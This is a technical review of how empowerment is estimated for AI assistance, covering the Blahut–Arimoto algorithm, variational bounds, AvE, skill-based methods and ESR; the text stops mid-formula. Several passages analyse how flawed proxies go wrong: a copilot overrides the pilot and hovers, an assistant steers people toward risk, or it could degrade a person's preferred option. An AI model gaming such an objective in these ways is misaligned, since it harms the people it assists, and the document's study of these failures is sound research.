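# Estimating Empowerment at Scale for AI Assistance

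## What empowerment measures and why an assistant must approximate it

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much an agent's actions can influence the states that follow. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a drive for animals and robots that have no particular task. They had noticed that money, social rank and a mobile position in a board game all give their owner more things to do next. They argued that an agent without instructions does well to seek such situations, or in their words to "keep your options open".

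Later researchers applied the idea to one agent helping another. An AI assistant normally has to work out what a person wants before it can help, and if it guesses wrong, it helps with the wrong thing. It could instead try to raise the person's empowerment and leave the choice of goal to them. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tried this with people playing a video game, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same approach to language models that complete text. Nobody can compute empowerment exactly outside very small worlds, so an assistant has to work from an estimate, and any error in the estimate becomes part of what the assistant tries to bring about.

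### From entropy to empowerment

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a variable with eight equally likely values has 3, and a variable whose value is certain has 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains when you know Y. The mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces your uncertainty about the other, on average.

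Suppose a door is open exactly when a two-position lever is up, and a person puts the lever up half the time. The door's state has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the lever's position removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a faulty circuit instead opens and shuts the door at random, the door's state still has 1 bit of entropy, but knowing the lever's position removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0. The mutual information is also 0 if the lever works but the person always leaves it up, because the door is then always open and its state has no entropy to remove.

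That last result is awkward for a measure of control, since the person could shut the door at any moment. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it is the mutual information between a channel's input and output, maximised over the choice of inputs. For the working lever, it is 1 bit whatever the person's habits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) point out in *Empowerment* that mutual information is symmetric and has no causal direction, whereas capacity assumes complete control over the input.

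Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from actions to later states. For a starting state s and a horizon of n steps,

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The distribution that achieves the maximum serves only to compute the number, and the agent never has to behave that way. The definition is also open-loop: it treats each sequence as fixed in advance, with no reaction to events along the way.

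Empowerment includes only differences that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with a box on an infinite grid, where five-step empowerment on open floor is 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby, to a minimum of 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits if the agent can sense where the box is. If the agent can't sense this, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere.

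### Counting reachable cells

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome, the definition of empowerment simplifies to log₂ R, where R is the number of reachable states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the argument in *Empowerment – An Introduction*. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the final state, so the conditional entropy is 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. This entropy is largest, at log₂ R, when all R states are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among them with equal probability.

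A person on a grid has five moves, which are a step in each of four directions and staying put. A step into a wall or a heavy block leaves them where they are. Over two steps there are 25 action sequences, which on open floor lead to 13 different cells, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. If the person is in a corner with a block on each of the two open sides, all 25 sequences end in the same cell, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If an assistant removes one block, the person can finish in 4 cells (the corner, the cell the block occupied, the cell beyond that, and the cell diagonal to the corner), which gives 2 bits. Removing the other block adds two more cells, for 6 cells and 2.58 bits.

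Removing the first block adds 2 bits of empowerment and removing the second adds 0.58, although the blocks are identical. The logarithm gives most weight to a person's first few options, which seems right for an assistant that should help trapped people first.

Empowerment depends heavily on the horizon. Salge and colleagues consider a maze of 100 cells and a horizon of 100 steps, long enough to get from any cell to any other. Empowerment is then log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, in every cell, so it can't be used to rank one cell above another.

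Counting cells also leaves out what is in them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as a capability to attain goals, which they regard as a key aspect of power. In their alternative, an assistant calculates the discounted probability that the person attains each possible goal. It then raises those probabilities to a power greater than one, adds them up and takes the logarithm. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain gets log₂ k bits, the same as by counting. The two measures differ when people are fallible, because Heitzig and Potham's includes a model of the person's limited rationality. Capacity is calculated over every sequence of moves the person could in principle carry out, including ones they would never find.

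### The exact algorithm and its cost

When the world is noisy, one action sequence can lead to several states, so counting reachable states no longer measures empowerment. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It needs a table of p(s′ | a), the probability of each final state s′ under each action sequence a, and proceeds as follows.

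1. Give every action sequence the same weight.
2. Work out p(s′), the mixture of final states that the current weights produce. For each sequence, compute how far its own outcomes depart from that mixture: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)].
3. Multiply the weight of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the weights sum to 1. Sequences with distinctive outcomes gain weight and redundant ones lose it.
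4. Average d(a) over the new weights, with the mixture brought up to date, to get the current estimate of empowerment. Stop if it has barely changed, and otherwise go back to step 2.

With both blocks gone, 11 of the 25 sequences that start in the corner end back there, 5 end in each neighbouring cell, 2 in the diagonal cell and 1 in each of the two far cells. Weighting the sequences equally therefore yields 2.11 bits. One pass of the algorithm divides each sequence's weight by the number of sequences that share its end cell, which makes the six cells equally likely and gives the full 2.58 bits. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one pass is enough in any discrete deterministic world.

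The method becomes impractical because its table grows too large. Mohamed and Rezende give the computational complexity as O(Nᴷ S²) for N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states, so the work grows with the number of action sequences times the square of the number of states. With five actions, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences over five steps and 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, over twenty.

The number of states can grow even faster. A 20-by-20 grid with one person on it has 400 states, and with a horizon of five the formula comes to about 500 million, which a computer can handle easily. But if the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, roughly 10¹²⁰. Movable objects also multiply the number of states, since every arrangement of them is a separate state, and a real kitchen has many such objects. To get exact values to compare with their estimates, Mohamed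 and Rezende limited themselves to environments of at most 400 states.

For continuous quantities such as position and speed, the capacity is infinite without noise, because an agent could encode unlimited digits in a real-valued action and read them back from a real-valued state. Assuming a noise level makes the capacity finite, but the result then depends on the level chosen. Rounding positions into bins also avoids the infinity, but it creates artefacts. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while an observer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent appears to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0 only because 1.5 is on a rounding boundary. Sampling the outcomes inside the Blahut–Arimoto loop removes the boundaries but still requires a noise model, and the published applications that Salge and colleagues review were too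 slow to run in real time.

### Assistance via empowerment

Du and colleagues needed a number that an assistant could compute while a person was playing. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment or AvE, which later work took as a baseline, uses reinforcement learning: the assistant learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. To the ordinary reward they add a term for the person,

R = R_original + c_emp · E_human,

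where R_original covers such matters as avoiding collisions, E_human is the estimated empowerment of the person in their present state, and c_emp sets how much the second term counts.

Their first test was a gridworld much like the corner above. A simulated person heads for a goal that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant can move heavy blocks into adjacent free cells. To estimate empowerment, the assistant samples 1,000 trajectories, counts the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) had introduced this kind of sparse sampling for deterministic, discrete worlds. In those worlds it can only undercount, and the states it misses are mostly at the far edge of the horizon. With a ten-step horizon, reaching a cell ten steps away in a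 straight line requires one particular sequence out of nearly ten million, which a thousand random runs will almost never include. In a noisy world, sparse sampling can also overcount, because chance events add final states to the count.

The competing method was goal inference, which keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it as the person moves. Du and colleagues trapped the simulated person behind four blocks in the centre of the grid or two blocks in a corner, and ran 100 trials with random goals.

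| Assistant | Centre: success (mean steps) | Corner: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Empowerment, by counting states | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Empowerment proxy, by variance | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
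| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further evidence, so nothing changed until the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. An assistant that raises empowerment clears that block for the same reason it clears any other. The price is speed. With the person in the centre, counting states took 4.8 steps on average against 2.57 for goal inference with a short and correct list of goals, and Du and colleagues accept that goal inference is the better choice where such a list exists. (The averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps in the top row describe only the half of the trials that succeeded.)

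The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Few people land it reliably. Du and colleagues trained a software copilot that could override the player's inputs. It received the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the flags, and it was rewarded partly for landing in the right place. Counting final states doesn't work in this game because space is continuous, so almost every run ends somewhere new. As a proxy, they simulated 10 random rollouts (sequences of actions) from each state and took the variance of the final positions.

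Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. Successful landings rose from 17% without the bonus to 33% with it (p < 0.0001), which is good evidence that the bonus helps people land. It is less clear whether the bonus leaves them more in control. On a seven-point scale, participants rated "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement" at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, and the statement that the copilot often overrode useful inputs at 4.5 with the bonus and 5.35 without. Both differences favored the bonus, but neither was significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions (p = 0.175 and 0.371). The only item that remained significant was that the copilot made parts of the task easier. Participants' comments suggest that the bonus made the craft steadier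 but gave them less command of the side thrusters.

### What the variance proxy rewards

Variance is a sensible stand-in under some conditions. For a one-dimensional channel with Gaussian noise, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the variance that the actions produce and N is the variance of the noise. If N is the same in every state, a wider spread of final positions means a higher capacity, and the two measures rank states in the same order. Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes homogeneous noise and a high signal-to-noise ratio. They also plotted it for a swinging pendulum whose empowerment was already known, and both plots peak at the upright position.

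Outside those conditions, the ranking can reverse. If rollouts from one state end at −10 or +10 equally often, the variance is 100, but two outcomes can carry at most 1 bit. If rollouts from another state end at any of 21 evenly spaced points from −10 to +10 with equal probability, the variance is only 36.7, but the outcomes can carry up to log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits. An assistant that maximises variance would steer the person into the state with two options rather than the one with 21, because variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while capacity depends on how many of them the person can select. Taken literally, the printed algorithm also pools all the coordinates into one list before taking the variance, so ten rollouts that all finish at the point (0, 10) would score 25 despite having no diversity.

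Variance also counts noise that nobody controls. If gusts of wind throw the craft to −10 or +10 whatever the pilot does, the variance is still 100 and the empowerment is 0, as with the faulty door. A NeurIPS reviewer of *AvE* (2020) asked what would happen if a smart wheelchair used the proxy to "empower" its occupant. The proxy would score jaywalking higher than using a pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking can end in many ways while using the crossing almost always ends on the far pavement.

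The same reviewer suspected that the bonus discourages landing, because rollouts that start close to the ground all finish in about the same place. The experiments support this, since the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover when Du and colleagues set c_emp too high. At the value they used in the study, 0.001, the reward for landing limited this tendency. The 33% therefore comes from a copilot that had its own reward for landing as well as the bonus, and is little evidence of how an assistant would behave with the variance term alone.

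The gridworld allows a rough comparison between the proxy and counting, since both were possible there. With the proxy, success hardly changed, but the person needed 40% more steps in the centre and 68% more in the corner, and the assistant occasionally blocked the goal. Du and colleagues accepted errors of this kind because the copilot had to keep learning while each participant played. They write that they "strongly prioritize computational efficiency over the numerical accuracy" of the estimate. Ten short rollouts per state were fast enough, whereas they judged the alternatives known in 2020, including Mohamed and Rezende's variational lower bound, too slow to use with a person in the loop.

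## The variational bound of Mohamed and Rezende and its successors

Mohamed and Rezende's method is slow, but in principle it avoids the two main faults of the variance proxy. Its estimate depends on how many outcomes the actions can select, regardless of how far apart those outcomes are, and noise does not raise it. The method uses a model to predict which actions the agent took, given where it started and where it ended up. If the predictions are good, the actions must have affected the outcome.

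### A bound built on guessing

Let a stand for a whole sequence of K actions, s for the starting state and s′ for the final state. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the reduction in uncertainty about the actions:

I(a; s′ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s′, s).

The first term is easy to compute because whoever runs the calculation chooses the distribution of action sequences. The second is −E[log p(a | s′, s)], where E is an average over experience and p(a | s′, s) is the true probability that action sequence a led from s to s′. Computing that probability requires a model of the environment, so Mohamed and Rezende replace it with a decoder q(a | s′, s), a neural network that estimates it.

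This replacement can only lower the result. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, which measures how far the two distributions differ, is the average of log p − log q and is never negative. E[log p] is therefore at least as large as E[log q], and

I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)].

The shortfall is the average KL divergence, which is zero if the decoder is perfect. David Barber and Felix Agakov had already published this bound, and Mohamed and Rezende applied it to empowerment. The bound holds for any distribution of action sequences, so maximizing the right-hand side also gives a lower bound on empowerment.

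In the lever and door example, if the lever is up half the time and the door works, a decoder can read the lever's position from the door without error, so the bound is 1 + log₂ 1 = 1 bit. If the door is faulty, the best a decoder can do is give each position a probability of ½, which makes the bound 1 + log₂ ½ = 0 bits. A decoder that always gives "up" a probability of 0.9 does worse, with a bound of 1 + ½ log₂ 0.9 + ½ log₂ 0.1 = −0.74 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, but this is still a valid lower bound on it.

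The environment's own probabilities enter the bound only through the average. The agent can therefore estimate that average from records alone, by taking the mean of log q over where it started, what it did and where it ended up, without calculating how likely any outcome was. This helps most with images, because guessing which of a few thousand action sequences preceded an image is ordinary supervised learning, whereas estimating the probability of one image among 2⁴⁰⁰ is infeasible.

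### The 2015 algorithm

Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the decoder and improving the distribution of action sequences, which they call the source.

1. They fit the decoder by maximum likelihood, adjusting the network until the actions in the records get as high a probability as possible. It guesses the first action from the two states and each later action with the help of the one before, so it never has to list every sequence.
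2. For a given decoder, the best source gives each sequence a weight proportional to exp(β · E[ln q(a | s′, s)]), where the average runs over that sequence's possible outcomes. Sequences that the decoder recognises reliably gain weight.
3. The number β comes from a cap on the source's entropy. Without the cap there may be no best source, since with Gaussian actions the variance can grow without limit.
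4. The weights have to be divided by their sum, Z(s), and the estimate of empowerment turns out to be (1/β) ln Z(s). But adding up the weights of all the sequences is the very expense that the method is meant to avoid. Mohamed and Rezende instead train a network h(a | s), whose probabilities sum to one, and a network ψ(s), which outputs a single number for each state. They minimise the squared difference between β ln q(a | s′, s) and ln h(a | s) + ψ(s). Since h can't change its total, ψ has to absorb ln Z(s).

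After training, ψ(s)/β gives the empowerment of a state in one forward pass. (Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, each worth 1.44 bits.)

In a deterministic world with β = 1 and a perfect decoder, Z is the number of reachable states. From the corner with both blocks gone, 11 of the 25 two-step sequences end where they began. Because these sequences share an end state, the decoder gives each a probability of 1/11, and together they add 1 to Z. Each of the other five reachable cells also adds 1, so Z is 6.

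Going from five steps to twenty multiplies the number of sequences in the exact calculation by about 30 billion, but it only quadruples the decoder's computation, which grows linearly with the horizon. This comparison doesn't include how much experience the networks need before they predict well. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information requires exponentially many samples without assumptions about the distribution.

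The guarantee is also weaker for ψ than for the bound it comes from. When β is below 1, the objective gives entropy more weight than mutual information does. At β = ½, for example, it gives 8 bits instead of 4 for sixteen perfectly decoded outcomes. ψ is also a fitted curve, so it can lie above its target as easily as below it.

### The tests

All of Mohamed and Rezende's experiments used a horizon of five steps. In small static rooms, they computed exact values by running Blahut–Arimoto on the states themselves, while their own method received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. Both methods found the highest empowerment in the same places, such as the centre of a large room and near the doors between two rooms. For the two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the states correctly but were off by a constant factor or offset.

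Mohamed and Rezende's other scenes had too many states to compute empowerment exactly. As in Klyubin and colleagues' grid, estimated empowerment was low around a fixed box and high around a movable one. In a pair of rooms with a locked door, it peaked near the key until the agent picked it up, and then at the door. An agent in a maze filling with lava walled itself off with bricks, and another, chased by a predator in a physics simulation, learned to keep away. These are the results one would hope for, but a fairly rough estimate could have produced them too.

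*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) ran a harder test of the 2015 method, using a ball in a box and a pendulum. The ball's empowerment is highest in the middle of the box, and the pendulum's is highest when upright, because gravity then helps the agent reach other states. The method estimated empowerment correctly for the ball but failed to give the pendulum's upright position a high value, so an agent trained on the estimate did not learn to balance there.

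### How a loose bound reverses a choice

Suppose an assistant can bring a person into state X, where four actions lead to four different outcomes, or state Y, where sixteen actions lead to sixteen different outcomes. The true empowerment is 2 bits in X and 4 bits in Y. If the decoder assigns a probability of 0.95 to the action the person took in X, the estimate there is 2 + log₂ 0.95 = 1.93 bits. If it assigns only 0.2 in Y, the estimate is 4 + log₂ 0.2 = 1.68 bits. The assistant picks X because its estimate is higher, even though the person has only a quarter as many options there.

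Both estimates are correct lower bounds, but they rank the states wrongly because one gap is 0.07 bits and the other is 2.32 bits. Even a poor decoder in Y would correct the ranking, as long as its probability was above about 0.24.

Errors of this kind are unlikely to average out, because a decoder tends to be least accurate where it has had the least training. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) encountered this problem with a related method in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. When their agent reached a new place, the decoder's predictions were wrong and the reward was low, which discouraged the agent from returning even though the place might have added to its control. An assistant with the same fault would tend to keep people in surroundings where its decoder was already accurate.

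### From action sequences to skills

Even an exact calculation of empowerment can mislead if it is open-loop, meaning that it assumes the agent fixes its actions in advance. Gregor and colleagues demonstrated this with a gridworld in which a narrow corridor opens onto a wide square. The square's cells alternate like a checkerboard between those where only left and right are safe and those where only up and down are safe. Any other action sends the agent to a trap in the corridor that it rarely escapes from. Moves also fail at random, so an agent that has fixed its actions in advance soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Exact open-loop empowerment, computed for horizons of one to six steps, is therefore low in the square and highest in the corridor. But an agent that observes its cell before each move can cross the square safely. Gregor and colleagues compare this to driving, which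 would be fatal for someone who had to choose every turn of the wheel beforehand. An assistant that relied on open-loop empowerment would steer people away from situations they could handle safely by reacting to what they see.

Their remedy was to replace action sequences with skills. A skill is a way of behaving, selected by a code z that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) receives along with the current state. The agent draws a code at random and follows the corresponding skill until it stops. A decoder then predicts the code from the starting and final states, and the agent's reward is log q(z | s, s′) − log p(z). The average reward is the same lower bound as before, with z in place of a. Training raises this bound by making the skills end in states that the decoder can tell apart.

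The difference is large in noisy worlds. In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms where random pushes follow each step, the estimate over 25 steps was equivalent to 4.7 reachable states for open-loop behaviour and 45.9 for behaviour that could react. Noise unrelated to the agent hardly affected the estimate. In another test, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower each one, while the environment picked the handwriting at random. The estimate was equivalent to 99.5 states, close to the 100 possible pairs of digits and far below the 3.6 billion possible pairs of images.

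Gregor and colleagues' version with explicit codes worked with 30 skills and a linear model, but failed with neural networks until they alternated between freezing the reward and freezing the policy. The results above come from a second version, which treats the actions as the code. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that this version has a biased reward in stochastic environments and settles on suboptimal solutions, so even the figure of 45.9 may be too low.

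Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, trace much of the trouble to the gap in the bound. The decoder learns to recognise only the agent's current skills. When the agent evaluates a candidate policy, the decoder misidentifies the new skills and underestimates their diversity, so the agent keeps its current ones. Levy and colleagues give the decoder the candidate policy's parameters as an extra input and train it on many variants of that policy.

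In a plain square room, Levy and colleagues' agent learned 8.0 nats of skills, or about 2,980 skills that the decoder could tell apart. Gregor and colleagues' explicit version and Levy and colleagues' method without the extra input each reached 4.1 nats, or about 60 skills. In the same room seen through noisy images, Levy and colleagues' full method reached 4.7 nats, Gregor and colleagues' version 0.5, and the method without the extra input 2.1. Some scores for other methods were negative. A low score can mean that the agent learned few skills or that the decoder failed to recognise them, and an assistant with only the score couldn't tell which.

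The tighter bound takes a lot of computation because the method trains a separate decoder for every parameter of the policy. Levy and colleagues therefore used only simple rooms and skills of seven actions. They also assume a learned model of the environment, and not needing one was one of the main attractions of the 2015 method. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) had proposed avoiding a full simulator by predicting compact encodings of future observations instead of the observations themselves.

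### Scaling Empowered Agents

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments so far. Its method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together. The first executes skills. The mutual information that these skills achieve from a given state is the agent's effective empowerment there, and it can't exceed the agent's empowerment, which is the maximum over all possible sets of skills. The second policy receives effective empowerment as its reward and learns to reach states where it is high. In each training episode, the second policy acts for 100 steps, then the first executes a randomly drawn skill for several hundred more.

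The decoder here is a classifier trained with the InfoNCE objective to pick the true code out of a batch of false ones. Its inputs are a starting state and a state a random number of steps later, so there is no fixed horizon. Another network learns to predict the classifier's future scores for each skill, and the estimate of empowerment is the average prediction over eight random skills.

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in these environments:

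- **Craftax-Classic** is a survival game with 17 actions, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off enemies. SEE unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no outside reward. Early in training it put up a shelter of plants and crafting tables.
- **Ant** is a four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 features of the state, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When it covered only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions.
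- **BuilderBench** has a robot gripper and three cubes. The gripper moved in behind the cubes and waited, and its skills knocked them different ways.

Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable as a baseline in the two robot environments. Its estimates were enormous at the start of training, and the ant barely moved. Ji and colleagues wrote their own version because no code was public. It also failed on the pendulum, as Zhao, Lu and colleagues had found.

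In theory, the classifier's average score is a lower bound however poor the classifier is, and it equals the effective empowerment if the classifier fits the agent's current behaviour perfectly. With a perfect fit and ideal policy updates, further training could never lower the effective empowerment, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions don't hold in practice. SEE's estimate can also overshoot the bound, since it comes from a fitted network, as ψ does. Ji and colleagues initially leave a correction term out of the reward because it discourages exploration, then phase it in so that the final number approximates a bound. In Craftax-Classic, the agent played best when the term was left out throughout training, with more than 9 achievements, but the resulting number no longer estimated a bound on empowerment.

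The opposite happened in Ant, where a more flexible classifier gave a higher empowerment estimate but the robot ended up far from the centre. A classifier that is too sensitive can tell skills apart by tiny movements that make no practical difference. Ji and colleagues add random noise to the robot states during training so that such movements don't count. The problem goes beyond the choice of classifier, since Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that a state in a continuous world can have unlimited empowerment and still be of almost no help with a new task.

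Someone also has to decide what the agent should have power over. In Craftax-Classic, the classifier saw only the player's inventory. If it had also seen health and hunger, the agent could have raised its score by learning skills that lower its own health. For an assistant, this decision would be about another person's life, and a better estimator would not settle it.

### Water-filling when the dynamics are known

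If the equations of motion are available, there is a way to estimate empowerment without a decoder. Near a given plan of action, one can approximate the final state as a linear function of small changes to the actions, plus Gaussian noise. The changes then act along independent directions, some of which move the final state further than others. The capacity is

½ Σ log₂(1 + gᵢpᵢ/N),

where gᵢ is how strongly direction i responds, pᵢ is the effort spent on it and N is the noise. The best way to divide a fixed total of effort is known as water-filling: the most responsive directions get effort first, and weaker ones get some only when the total is large enough. Zhao, Lu and colleagues learned a representation in which this linear picture roughly holds, and their estimate did rate the upright pendulum highly.

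*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses known dynamics and recomputes the linear approximation around each plan the controller considers. With empowerment as its only objective, a simulated one-legged robot got up after a fall and settled into a crouch. In a second task, the controller had to swing up a pole on a moving cart. With one standard planner, empowerment alone kept the pole upright 76% of the time, and adding a bare signal for being upright raised this to 99%. The signal alone failed. With a double pendulum, the figures were 3% for empowerment alone and 46% for empowerment plus the signal.

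The method needs many simulated rollouts, and looking further ahead doesn't reliably improve the results. It also depends on the linear approximation, which is reasonable for a pole but poor for a locked door, where a small change to the actions does nothing until the person has the key.

### A person in place of the agent

All the experiments with these estimators involve a lone agent measuring its own options, with no assistant or person being helped. Moving the method to assistance is harder than swapping one set of actions for another, because the lone agent makes its own training data by trying whatever sequences or skills the algorithm proposes. In Craftax-Classic, Ji, Lin and colleagues also copied the state of the game and ran new skills from each copy. An assistant can't have a person walk every possible route across the kitchen or start the same moment again. It can train a decoder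 on what it sees the person do, but then it measures at most the person's effective empowerment, which is 0 bits for someone who always leaves the lever up.

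## Contrastive successor representations for assisting a person

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) accept this restriction and make effective empowerment the assistant's objective. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), can work from images and needs no model of the environment or list of candidate goals. It does need to observe the person's actions and the states that follow.

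### Influence at a random distance

ESR has no fixed horizon. It picks a future state s⁺ by moving forward along the record one step at a time, stopping with probability 1 − γ after each step. The number of steps then has a geometric distribution. With γ = 0.9 the average is ten steps, and near futures are more likely than distant ones. If a is the person's current action, its influence is

I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[log P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)].

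The numerator is the probability of that future given what the person just did, and the denominator is its probability given only the state. The assistant maximises the sum of this quantity over time, with later steps discounted by γ, so it is rewarded for creating situations in which the person's actions will matter later.

ESR considers one action at a time. After that action, the person behaves as usual and can react to events, so ESR avoids the fault that made open-loop empowerment undervalue Gregor and colleagues' checkerboard square. But both probabilities depend on how the person actually behaves, and ESR does not maximise over what they could do.

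### The predictable person

Suppose a person can go to either the kitchen or the garden. If they choose each equally often, their effective empowerment is 1 bit. If they go to the kitchen 99% of the time, it is 0.08 bits, because an observer who knows their habits learns almost nothing from seeing which way they turn. If they always go to the kitchen, it is 0. The garden is equally accessible in all three cases, and the capacity is always 1 bit. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would have little reason to keep the garden gate unlocked in the second case and none in the third.

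The assistant could also raise the person's effective empowerment by making their favourite option worse. If it let the kitchen get so dirty that the person no longer preferred it, they would split their visits evenly, and their effective empowerment would rise from 0.08 to 1 bit.

Myers and colleagues regard the focus on actual behaviour as an advantage, since they want to help people reach the states they want rather than every possible state. This is a fair point, because capacity includes moves that people would never find, as Heitzig and Potham object. The problem is also smaller if the assistant pools data from many people, because a group with different errands looks unpredictable at the fork even if each person always makes the same turn.

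Myers and colleagues also interpret effective empowerment geometrically, but their interpretation fails for the predictable person. Each action leads to a distribution over future states, and averaging these distributions, weighted by how often the person takes each action, gives a central one. They remark that the mutual information equals the largest KL divergence of any action's distribution from this centre. For the person with the 99% habit, the divergence is log₂(1/0.99) = 0.01 bits for the kitchen and log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits for the garden. The mutual information is the weighted average of the two, 0.08 bits, rather than the larger one. The remark is correct for the person who chooses evenly, because both divergences are then 1 bit.

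*The Geometry of Empowerment*, which shares three authors with the ESR paper, contains the correct version. Ji and colleagues prove that when the choice of skills maximises the mutual information, every skill in use is equally far from the centre, and that this distance is the empowerment. For any choice of skills, the largest distance from the centre is at least the capacity, so the mutual information can equal that distance only when it has reached the capacity. The picture of an assistant enlarging the set of futures open to a person therefore fits empowerment, but ESR optimises something else.

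### Two scores and a subtraction

A successor representation is a learned summary of which states are likely to come later, given the present one. In a small world it can be a table with a row for each present state and a column for each future state. In a large world the table would be too big to fill in, so ESR trains neural networks to turn states into vectors. The dot product of two vectors indicates how likely one state is to be reached later from the other.

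The training objective is InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Each batch contains N recorded moments, each with its present x and a state y that came later. For each x, the network scores all N future states, and training raises the score of the true one relative to the others. The false ones are a random sample of states, so the odds that a candidate is the true one are proportional to p(y | x)/p(y). The optimal score is the logarithm of that ratio plus an offset that doesn't affect the choice among candidates.

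The offset can differ from one present to another, so *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) writes it as c(x). If ESR's scores had such offsets, its reward would favour some states for reasons unrelated to the person's control. Myers and colleagues train the network in both directions, so it also has to pick the true present for each future. The best score then has the same offset everywhere.

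ESR learns three representations:

- φ(s, aᴿ, a) encodes the state, the assistant's action aᴿ and the person's action a.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) encodes the same without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) encodes the future state.

After ideal training, the two scores are

φ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, a) / P(s⁺)] + c₁

φ′ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ) / P(s⁺)] + c₂.

P(s⁺), the overall frequency of the future state, is in both, so subtracting removes it:

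(φ − φ′) · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, a) / P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ)] + c₁ − c₂.

This difference is the assistant's reward, and its average is the mutual information, apart from the constant. Myers and colleagues say that the constant doesn't change which policy is best. That is true if all episodes are the same length, but otherwise a positive constant would give the assistant more reward for prolonging an episode.

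Suppose the person who chooses evenly at the fork goes to the kitchen, and the kitchen accounts for 10% of all recorded future states. Without the constants, the scores are log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 and log₂(0.5/0.1) = 2.32, so the reward is 1 bit. If the kitchen accounts for only 1%, the scores are 6.64 and 5.64, and the reward is still 1 bit. With the person with the 99% habit, the assistant gets 0.01 bits for each trip to the kitchen and 6.64 bits for each rare trip to the garden.

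Ji and colleagues give these ratios a concrete interpretation in discrete worlds. Someone who picks a direction at random needs two attempts on average to end up in the garden, and someone who commits to turning right needs one. The saving is the logarithm of 2/1, or 1 bit. They prove that the mutual information between skills and future states is the average of these savings. The same calculation works for single actions.

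The assistant learns alongside the person through reinforcement learning. It acts, stores what happened, updates the three networks, and then updates its policy using the new reward.

### A floor under the average reward

Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and how well the person does. If 𝓔 is the discounted sum that the assistant maximises and J is the person's average reward, then

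√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) J,

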